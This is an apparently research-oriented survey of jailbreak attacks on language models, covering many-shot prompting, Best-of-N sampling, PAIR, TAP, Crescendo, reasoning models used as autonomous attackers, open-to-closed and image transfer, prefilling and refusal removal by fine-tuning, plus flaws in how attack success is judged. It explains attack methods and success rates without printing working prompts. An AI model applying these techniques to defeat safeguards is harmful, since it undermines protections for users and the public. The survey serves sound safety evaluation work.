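Surveys often rank attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. Wu and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which more internal access allows stronger and more lasting damage. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability* says, more cautiously, that attacks using gradients or output probabilities often do better than handwritten ones.

An attacker who holds a model's weights can also run every black-box attack, so white-box access can't make the best available attack any worse. But a given white-box method won't necessarily beat every black-box one. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. One of the attacks, LLM-Adaptive, is guided by the target's probabilities where these are available, and the paper labels it black-box in one place and white-box in another. It averaged a 58% success rate across the ten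 models, behind two black-box attacks, ReNeLLM (67%) and ActorBreaker (61%). It also used the most tokens, about 444,000 per request on one Llama model, compared with under 6,000 for ReNeLLM.

The average combines very different results for open-weight and closed models, though. On the five open-weight models, LLM-Adaptive succeeded 91% to 99% of the time, and no other attack did better on any of them. It also gave the most consistent results from one attempt to the next. On four of the five closed models, it succeeded only 0% to 5% of the time. The benchmark therefore supports the common claim for models whose internals the attacker can use, but shows that the ranking means little for other models. It did not include GCG or either of the 2023 methods called AutoDAN, so it can't show how those compare.

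An attack's success also depends on the type of model. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's open-weight models resisted some automated attacks fairly well but were more vulnerable to handwritten prompts. Safety training that covers one kind of input may miss another, regardless of the attacker's access to the model.

### White-box testing as a worst-case check

Developers always have white-box access to their own models, so they can test against a stronger attacker than most they will face. Jain and colleagues thought complete resistance to such an attacker was too strict a standard for a hosted model and should remain an aspiration. They proposed judging defences mainly against attackers who lack the weights and have limited computing power. On that view, a defence is useful if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if a determined attacker with full access could still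 succeed.

A strong attacker is a realistic assumption for an open-weight model. Lermen and colleagues had urged developers to assess fine-tuning before releasing weights, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most detailed published example. In that work, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

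The exercise showed that testing the released version can give misleading results. On one biology test that asked for long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the altered version did better than human experts. On tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the altered version still fell well short of the experts.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" biological, chemical or cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI believes a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on most of the biology tests and only slightly better than other open-weight models. Its lead over those models probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, since the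 researchers had not given them the same extra training. These findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

If an attack succeeds in a check of this kind, the weakness is real, but if it fails, the search may just have been too weak. Jain and colleagues point out that many defences for image models appeared to work because they stalled the attacker's optimiser, but attacks adapted to these defences later broke them. GCG's low success rate on GPT-OSS-20B could have a similar explanation. Better methods may also appear after a release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

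## How do black-box attacks work from outputs alone?

Someone attacking a hosted chatbot can see its replies but not its weights or gradients. Black-box attacks differ mainly in how much they use those replies. Some ignore them and send a prompt written in advance. Some check only whether an attempt worked, and others use a second model to choose the next attempt based on each reply.

| Family | What the attacker uses from the replies | Requests sent per goal | Weakness it exploits |
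|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, unusual formats, encodings, less common languages | Nothing | One to a few dozen | Competing objectives, or gaps in safety training |
| Many-shot prompts | Nothing | One, but very long | Learning from examples in the prompt |
| Repeated sampling | Whether an attempt succeeded | A hundred to 10,000 | Randomness in replies and sensitivity to small changes |
| PAIR and TAP | The text of each reply | About 20 to 80 | Sensitivity to wording and framing |
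| Crescendo and other conversational attacks | The text of each reply, which also becomes part of the next prompt | About 10 to 50 | Harmful intent spread over several messages |

### Personas, formats and languages

Personas such as DAN exploit competing objectives, while encodings, unusual formats and less common languages exploit mismatched generalisation. Both kinds of prompt are fixed, so developers can train models against them once they are public.

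Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 harmful requests to six models with reasoning switched off, allowing the same number of tries for every attack of a given type. With five tries per request, DAN and two other well-known personas succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they succeeded on at most 1% of requests, while the same requests without a jailbreak succeeded on 7% and 5%, respectively. Luo and Han attribute the personas' lower success on these two models to safety training against fixed personas.

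Disguised formats have lasted better. With 36 tries per request, the most successful one, SeqBreak, worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for plain requests. MultiJail, which translates requests into other languages, worked on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5 but on none to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Developers can add a language or a cipher to the training data, but the number of possible formats has no obvious limit.

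Some older success rates for attacks in languages with little text online may also be inflated. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into such languages and tried them on three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% when they counted only replies that another model judged to be specific and convincing answers. Of 50 Vicuna replies they read, 31 only translated the request back into English. They did not check the judge model against human ratings, so 2.7% may be too low, but the 96.0% clearly counts harmless replies as successes.

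### Many-shot jailbreaking

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack. They filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and put the real request at the end. The attack became practical when context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

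Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent or deceptive content. The examples didn't have to be about the same topic as the final request, provided they were varied enough. This matters because an attacker who already had answers on the topic would hardly need a jailbreak. The attack requires API access because ordinary chat apps don't let users insert an invented history.

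The effect of adding examples was regular enough to predict. If n is the number of examples, then on average

−ln p(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start, α sets how fast each further example helps, and K sets the limit that the reply's probability approaches as the prompt grows, which is 1 if K is zero and lower if K is positive. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when the examples taught harmless tasks such as trivia questions, so the attack probably uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. Removing that mechanism would make a model less useful. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 also learned faster from the examples, which made them easier to attack this way.

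The formula shows why training gave only partial protection. Both ordinary safety training and training aimed at this attack raised C but left α almost unchanged. With K at zero, the number of examples needed to bring −ln p down to some level L is

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

If α were 0.5, doubling C would quadruple the number of examples needed. That may be enough to stop the attack on a model with a short context window, but if the provider later extends the window, the attacker has room for the extra examples. Combining techniques can also reduce the number of examples needed, and the research organisation FAR.AI has tested other combinations. Anil and colleagues considered limiting the context length undesirable because it would make models less useful.

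In tests, adding warnings before and after the incoming text was a better defense than training. The warnings cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2% on one category of requests. The tests did not measure how much the warnings interfered with legitimate long prompts.

### Repeated sampling

A setting called temperature controls how much a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100, someone who keeps asking will eventually get the other reply. For independent attempts with the same probability of success p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

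1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, repeating each one unchanged 100 times at a common default temperature. Half of the requests produced at least one answer that their stricter judge rated harmful.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made repeating a request much more effective by making small random changes to the text before each attempt. The attacker only needs to know whether each attempt worked. On GPT-4o, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 56% of requests, about 22 times the rate for repeating the request unchanged. With 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests, the success rates were 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single plain attempt on Claude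 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time.

People checked every reply that the automatic judge had flagged, because even occasional errors by the judge would add up over 10,000 replies. The changes don't seem to have had any special meaning for the models. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts:

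−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, which implies that b is about 0.28. The curve through those two points gives 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Forecasts fitted to the first 1,000 attempts differed from the final results by 4.6 percentage points on average.

A mixture of easy and hard requests can produce this slow, steady rise. Some requests have a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt and are almost certain to succeed within 50 attempts. Others have a one in 10,000 chance on each attempt, so 100 attempts give only about a 1% chance of success. The overall success rate climbs quickly while the easy requests are succeeding, then slows as only hard ones remain.

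In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the result isn't a true power law. In Biroli's theory, the distribution of request difficulty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law would require. The exponent then increases slowly with the number of attempts, and an attacker who makes many attempts does better than a power law predicts. On five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, fits to 100 variations predicted the results of 10,000. Most of these tests added noise to the models' internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker can't do, although Biroli found the same structure with changes to the text. The theory would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with higher success rates.

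Under both versions, rate limits are unlikely to solve the problem. On the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting an attacker from 10,000 attempts to 1,000 lowers the success rate only from 78% to about 62%. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within 100 attempts, which cost $9 on GPT-4o. Business customers routinely send far more requests than that. Rate limits help mainly against the hardest requests. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a limit of 100 attempts holds the attacker to about a 10% chance, whereas 10,000 attempts make success almost certain.

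Account monitoring looks more promising, because an ordinary customer rarely sends hundreds of slightly altered copies of a request that the model keeps refusing. Hughes and colleagues did not test monitoring, but they did test circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful output. With 10,000 attempts at each request, their attack still succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama model that used this defence.

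### PAIR and TAP

Repeated sampling does not use failed attempts to improve later ones. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, a judge scores the target's reply, and the attacker model uses the reply and score to improve the prompt. This resembles following a gradient, except that the attacker model chooses each change by analyzing what went wrong. TAP, introduced soon after, explores several revisions at once and drops the unpromising ones.

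PAIR often found a jailbreak within twenty queries, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a more than 250-fold improvement on GCG. It needs no graphics processor of its own. Its prompts are ordinary sentences, so perplexity filters are of little use against them. It worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Gemini Pro but was less successful against Llama 2 and the first two generations of Claude. The paper proposed using PAIR's prompts as training data to teach models to refuse them.

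Later tests have found lower success rates, partly because their judges are stricter. Nguyen and colleagues allowed PAIR up to nine replies per request. It succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests to their three small models when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 8% to 34% according to a stricter judge. In Luo and Han's tests, TAP succeeded on 36% of requests to GPT-4o and 17% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, with 80 tries per request. Sending the plain request 80 times succeeded on 11% and 9%, respectively, so TAP did about twice as well as repeated asking on the Claude model.

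### Crescendo and other conversations

PAIR's target receives only the latest version of the request, whereas the target of a conversational attack also receives the earlier messages, including its own replies. Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described in 2024, begins with harmless questions on a subject and moves gradually towards the forbidden one. Each message looks similar to the last, and by the end the model is continuing a conversation in which it has complied throughout. Safety training tends to work best when a single message makes the harmful intent explicit.

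Several similar attacks followed, with reported success rates above 80% or 90%. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on the 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's original budget and judge, then under equal conditions. In the second comparison, each attack could send up to ten messages and could not start over, and a success had to satisfy three different judges.

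| Attack | GPT-4o, original conditions | GPT-4o, equal conditions | GPT-5, original conditions | GPT-5, equal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

The ranking changed almost completely. Chain of Attack fell from first place on both models to third, and most of its original lead came from a lenient judge and a larger budget. Crescendo and X-Teaming held up best. Both write each message based on the target's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be the reason. If so, the replies give an attacker useful information even when they contain nothing harmful.

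Every attack did worse on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o. OpenAI runs safety classifiers and a monitor around GPT-5, so these results are for the whole system, and the improvement need not come from the model's training. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can detect gradual escalation that would not be visible in any single message.

### Reasoning models and teams of models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*), tested whether an off-the-shelf reasoning model could jailbreak other models with little more than written instructions, whereas PAIR and its successors add much more scaffolding around the attacker model. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with each of nine target models, pursuing one of 70 harmful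 goals in each conversation. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, reserving 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals got a top-scoring reply at least once. Each goal had 360 chances to get one (four attackers × nine targets × ten turns), so this rate does not describe any particular model. Among the individual targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply for 2.86% of the goals, o4-mini for 34.29%, GPT-4o for 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 for 90%.

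The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the goals against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and worked against the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped once it had succeeded, in some cases refusing on ethical grounds to continue.

Two controls support the claim that the conversations were responsible. When the researchers put the goals directly to the target models, none gave top-scoring replies to more than 4.28% of the goals. When DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, was the attacker on a subset of goals, only four of 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the attack requires reasoning, but one non-reasoning model is weak evidence for this. Qwen3's poor results also show that reasoning alone is not enough.

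The attackers were only partly autonomous. They failed when they received only a brief order to jailbreak the target, and they mostly used persuasive strategies that their longer instructions had suggested. Still, the study shows that a single set of instructions can replace a skilled person in thousands of conversations. It did not establish that the harmful replies were accurate, since the researchers could check only some of them.

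The researchers found that a simple countermeasure worked surprisingly well. To every message sent to the targets, they attached a fixed instruction to refuse if any earlier message in the conversation had sought harmful material. When DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker on ten of the goals, five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply. As with the warnings against many-shot prompts, nobody measured how often the instruction made the targets refuse harmless requests.

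X-Teaming (2025) divides the work among several agents, which plan strategies, hold the conversation and revise messages that fail. In Zhang and colleagues' tests under equal conditions, it was the most successful attack on GPT-5, with a 25.2% success rate, but Crescendo beat it on GPT-4o and two Llama models. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeated random variation within one strategy could do about as well as a pool of planned strategies. Using several agents therefore seems to give a modest advantage, at least when the attack is limited to ten messages.

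How good the attacker model is may matter more than how many agents there are. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets with PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and an attack based on persuasion. They used open-weight models as attackers, after removing the models' refusals by fine-tuning. Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often. For a given target, the results fitted an S-shaped curve:

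ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = c + k × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

Attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues infer that human testers will find future models harder to break, and that each stronger open-weight model will put existing systems at greater risk.

Hagendorff and colleagues describe a similar danger as "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking the safety training of others. The two studies agree about attackers but leave different impressions of how the danger will change. If more capable targets are harder to break, as Panfilov and colleagues found, the danger is mainly to older models that companies keep in service. But newer targets have usually had more safety training too, and a correlation can't separate its effect from that of capability. Four early Llama models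 were much harder to break than their capability predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can make up for a lack of capability.

Specialised training can help attackers in the same way. A later update to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attacker models trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour. Some with only a billion parameters jailbroke much larger models. A small model's general capability is therefore an imperfect guide to how dangerous it could be as an attacker.

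### How far the results hold on newer models

Most of the success rates above are for models released in 2023 and 2024. The GPT-5 results for Crescendo and X-Teaming suggest that attacks that adapt to the target's replies now succeed less often but still sometimes work. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models with content filters on, using jailbreaks that included fixed prompts, ciphers and PAIR. GPT-5 ranked first overall, but the ranking also covers privacy, factual accuracy and other matters, so it is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

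None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and the many-shot and repeated-sampling curves are also untested on those models. The curves could have very different constants there even if their general shape is the same. Anyone who repeats the PAIR or Crescendo experiments on a new model will also need to update the attacker because, on Panfilov and colleagues' curve, an old attacker would do badly against a more capable target even if the target's safety training had not improved.

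## Can an attack built on an open model work on a closed one?

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. If attacks transferred reliably, keeping a model's weights private would protect it much less than it seems. An attacker could download an open model, use its gradients to find a jailbreak, and send only the finished prompt to the closed one, so the provider would never see the failed attempts. This approach worked well on several closed models in 2023, but later results have been much less consistent.

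### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues used GCG to build strings on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then sent them with 388 harmful requests to five closed models.

| Target | Request alone | Better of two strings built on Vicuna | At least one of four strings worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
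| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The last column gives the attacker several tries at each request and, for PaLM-2 (a Google model), eight replies to each prompt. Even so, the strings clearly worked on models whose weights the researchers had never seen. Transfer improved during the first half of the search and then began to fall, apparently because GCG was fitting the string to peculiarities of the open models.

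Zou and colleagues suspected that the high rate on GPT-3.5 had to do with Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies, which made it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the attack then worked better on those models. Their explanation fits the low rate on Claude 2, but it doesn't account for the PaLM-2 result, which the extra replies probably explain in part.

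### Later tests of text attacks

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, rebuilt strings on the same open models and tested them on 13 open models, including the originals. On average, the strings did not increase harmful answers from Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B, even on the requests used in the search, where success should have been easier. Strings built on Llama-2-7B-Chat also failed on the 13B model from the same family.

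The resistant models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Strings transferred more often to models that had only learned to imitate good answers, but even there the results varied. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and found little transfer to GPT-4. They don't think their findings contradict the 2023 ones, and object mainly to the claim that such strings work on models in general.

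More recently, Luo and Han included GCG prompts in a comparison of attacks. With 15 tries per request, the prompts succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, 15% to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests succeeded on 56%, 7% and 5%, so the attack did no better than plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4.

| Study | Targets | Requests | How it judged success | Tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
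| Zou and colleagues | Five closed models | 388 | Any reasonable attempt to comply | Any of four strings | 2% to 87% |
| Meade and colleagues | 13 open models | 25, chosen for variety | Llama Guard, a safety classifier | Average of three strings | No transfer to several preference-trained models |
| Luo and Han | Included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | A judge model from HarmBench | Any of 15 | 99%, 15% and 2% |

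Much of the disagreement comes from these choices. Counting a request as broken if any of four strings works gives a much higher success rate than averaging over the strings, and a lenient judge raises it further. The choice of target model matters at least as much, since GPT-3.5 is vulnerable in all three studies.

Other transferred attacks do better on some newer models. In Luo and Han's tests, prompts from a method called Adaptive succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9% of those to GPT-4o. This is the clearest recent evidence that a prompt developed on one model can still jailbreak a much stronger one, although Claude Sonnet 4 has since been replaced and the researchers had switched off its reasoning. According to its introduction, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview with the security researcher Matt Fredrikson,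 covers jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but the introduction gives no model names or dates. Fredrikson was also an author of the 2023 GCG paper, so the remark may refer to that work.

Prompts written against a strong model can work better on a weaker one. Xu and colleagues built prompts on four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tried them on three smaller open ones. They divided each attack's success rate on the new model by its rate on the original. For PAIR the average ratio was 1.34, so its prompts worked better on the new models than on the originals. Xu and colleagues suggest that a prompt written against a model with strong safety training may fail on that model but still work on one with weaker training. An attacker who practises on a small open model before trying a frontier system has the opposite, harder task.

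The attacker also can't see the closed model's system prompt, which Park and colleagues found can greatly raise or lower an attack's success rate.

### Images

Many language models also accept images. In a common design, a vision model turns the picture into activations and a small connector passes them to the language model. An attacker with the weights can use gradients to adjust the pixels, which is far easier than searching over words.

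These image attacks work very well on the models used to build them, but they have mostly failed to transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. An image built against eight models at once jailbroke all eight and none of the others. Images transferred no better when the target shared a vision model or a language model with the models used to build them.

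Schaeffer and colleagues found that attack images transferred only between near-copies, and then only partially. When two models had started from identical parts and one had received additional training data, an image built on the first raised the second's score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. An image built on eight near-copies of a target together worked almost as well on the target itself, but an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model.

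Results on commercial models are mixed. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that images built on a 7-billion-parameter model barely affected GPT-5, which gave harmful answers to 24% of requests without the attack and 26% with it. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes this to the difference in size between the models. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a different attack and reports success rates of 52.3% and 68.9% on two systems, one of them Gemini. Those rates come from a GPT-based judge, which the paper does not treat as equal to human labels. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) finds that images altered using open models can make frontier models misread them and can cause image moderation to fail. Image attacks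 can therefore transfer to models with private weights, even if jailbreaks of this kind are harder to transfer than the early text results suggested.

### Why some attacks transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation for the difference between text and images. They start with a simplified model that turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x) and then into an output:

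f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second model could give exactly the same output for every input but have its internal coordinates rotated by some matrix Q. An attack that changes the input would then transfer perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the representation, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal only if δ and Qδ have the same component along w.

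For a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first model also affects the second, but the average size of the effect is only roughly √(2/(πH)) times the original. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is an input language models share, while an image acts more like a direct change to a model's activations. To test this, they built "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed to a language model in place of words. These jailbroke the models they were built on but had little effect on others. When text strings built on two vision-language models were tried on 14 others, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The strings tended to work better on models that shared a language model with the original two. The theory explains why text attacks can transfer,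 but it can't predict when they will, because real models only approximately compute the same thing.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict when a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another, in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and collected ten replies to each. To compare the models, they gave each the same 10,000 harmless prompts and, for every prompt, recorded the 100 others that the model represented as closest to it. The more two models' lists overlapped, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair with high overlap showed weak transfer, although some pairs with low overlap showed strong transfer.

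They then ran a version of the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed, using open models in place of closed ones. They trained three models to imitate the answers that a model from another family gave to harmless questions. In one pair, this raised the overlap from 0.28 to 0.42. After the training, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator were more likely to work on the model it had copied. The prompts and the target had not changed, so the imitator had become a better guide to which existing prompts would work. New prompts built on the imitator also transferred better than prompts built on the same model before the training.

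This result is worrying for hosted models because the researchers never showed the imitator how the target answers a harmful question. A provider watching for harmful requests would have seen nothing unusual at that stage. Angell and colleagues conclude that safety training alone is not enough and recommend adding separate classifiers around the model. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and they did not copy a closed model. The experiment also can't show whether attacks transfer because of shared representations or shared training data, since imitation makes both more alike.

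The two explanations are compatible, even though Gupta and colleagues emphasise differences between representations and Angell and colleagues emphasise similarities. Angell and colleagues' measure depends only on which prompts are close together, so rotating a model's coordinates doesn't affect it. The two rotated models in Gupta and colleagues' proof would score as identical, yet an attack on their representations would still fail to transfer. A high score is a reason to expect text attacks to transfer, but it is little evidence about image attacks.

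### Partial access to a closed model

Some hosted services give customers more than text, such as token probabilities, which makes an attacker less dependent on transfer. In the earlier example, the log probability of a helpful opening rose from −9 to −6. Someone who saw only replies would get that opening about once in 8,000 attempts before the change and once in 400 after it. They would need hundreds or thousands of requests to detect the improvement, but only two if they could see the probabilities. Xu and colleagues say this kind of feedback makes the search for a jailbreak efficient.

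Providers can withhold the probabilities or return them only for the most likely tokens, in which case an attacker can't see the probability of the helpful opening until it is already fairly likely. In 2025 OpenAI's API returned probabilities for at most 20 candidates at each position, and Anthropic's returned none. LLM-Adaptive, which uses probabilities where it can, mostly failed on the newer closed models in Xu and colleagues' tests. Restricted access may be one reason, and better safety training may be another.

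Some APIs have also given partial access by letting developers write the first words of the reply. This feature, called prefilling, is useful for getting answers in a fixed format, but it also lets an attacker skip the tokens on which shallow safety training has most of its effect. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that many GCG strings made prefilling more effective on the open model Gemma 2. Prefilling already supplies an agreeable opening, so the strings must also affect the rest of the reply.

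A provider can refuse to accept a partly written reply. Anthropic offered prefilling for years but stopped supporting it with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Developers can also train models to recover from a bad opening, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2. Only this training helps with open-weight models, since whoever runs the model can write its first words.

An attacker can also use a fine-tuning service to try to remove a hosted model's refusals. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would screen the training data for unsafe examples. But even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, which is why Angell and colleagues had to add refusals to their own training data. Screening therefore can't catch everything, and a provider also needs to test the fine-tuned model. That model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can filter its replies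 or shut it down.

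## How is resistance to jailbreaks measured, and how do current models score?

Researchers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that this rate depends on the attack, the defence, the sample of requests, the judge and settings such as the number of tries, as well as on the model. When they had a judge reassess the same stored replies, the success rate changed depending on how the request was described to the judge. They also found that a low rate was not always a sign of safety, because sometimes the model had only failed to carry out a disguised request.

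Some researchers now also measure resistance by the money, working time or computation needed to jailbreak a model. By one of these measures, the most and least resistant of four leading models differed by a factor of more than 100 in July 2026.

### Requests, attempts and adaptive attacks

Developers protect some subjects much better than others, so the attack success rate depends heavily on which requests a test includes. A test made up mostly of requests for insults and political lobbying can give a high rate on a model that reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. Ambiguous requests also raise the rate, because the test can count a reasonable answer to a question with ordinary uses as a successful attack.

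The number of attempts can matter even more. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the formula for repeated sampling gives the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts as

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

If attempts are independent, a model that refuses 98% of the time in a single-attempt test has an 87% chance of failing at least once against someone who tries 100 times.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. The 2% is usually an average over requests of differing difficulty. If one request in five succeeds 10% of the time and the other four never do, the average is 2%, but even 100 attempts at each request will succeed on only 20% of them. A filter that recognises a particular prompt will also block it every time. But an attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts than on the first.

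Comparisons between attacks are unfair if one attack gets more attempts than another. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations use the same requests and judge for every attack but keep each method's original search settings. It recommends giving each black-box attack the same number of calls to the target model.

Static tests can also make a defence look far stronger than it is. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically to counter 12 recent defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

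### Errors by the judge

Large studies produce far more replies than people can read, so most of them use a language model as the judge. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 replies. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbreaks (false positives) and missed 23.6% of the real ones (false negatives). If t is the true success rate, a judge with these error rates reports

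reported rate = 0.764 × t + 0.023 × (1 − t)

When the true attack success rate is 1%, the judge's estimate is about 3%, and three in four of the replies it flags are false alarms. When the true rate is 50%, its estimate is 39%. False alarms and missed jailbreaks cancel out at a true rate of about 9%, so the judge makes a model look weaker than it is below that rate and stronger above it.

The check itself produced a result similar to the 1% case. The judge flagged two of 100 randomly chosen replies from GPT-5.5, and the human reviewers decided that neither was a jailbreak.

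Repeated attempts make at least one false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of replies at random, 100 failed attempts at a request have a 90% chance of producing at least one false positive. This is why Hughes and colleagues had people check every flagged reply.

FAR.AI's published error rates for its judge may be slightly too low. Five members of its red team, who specialise in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology, labelled the replies. When a label disagreed with the judge, the team assessed the reply again without seeing either verdict, and this changed 18 of 84 labels in the judge's favour. The team did not recheck replies where the label and the judge agreed, so the review could only reduce the measured error. Before the review, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

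MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7% for the judge in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. If these terms mean false negatives and false positives, the judge misses fewer real jailbreaks than FAR.AI's judge but raises false alarms about 13 times as often. It would then report a jailbreak success rate of about 30% when the true rate was 1%. MLCommons considers the error rates too high for important decisions.

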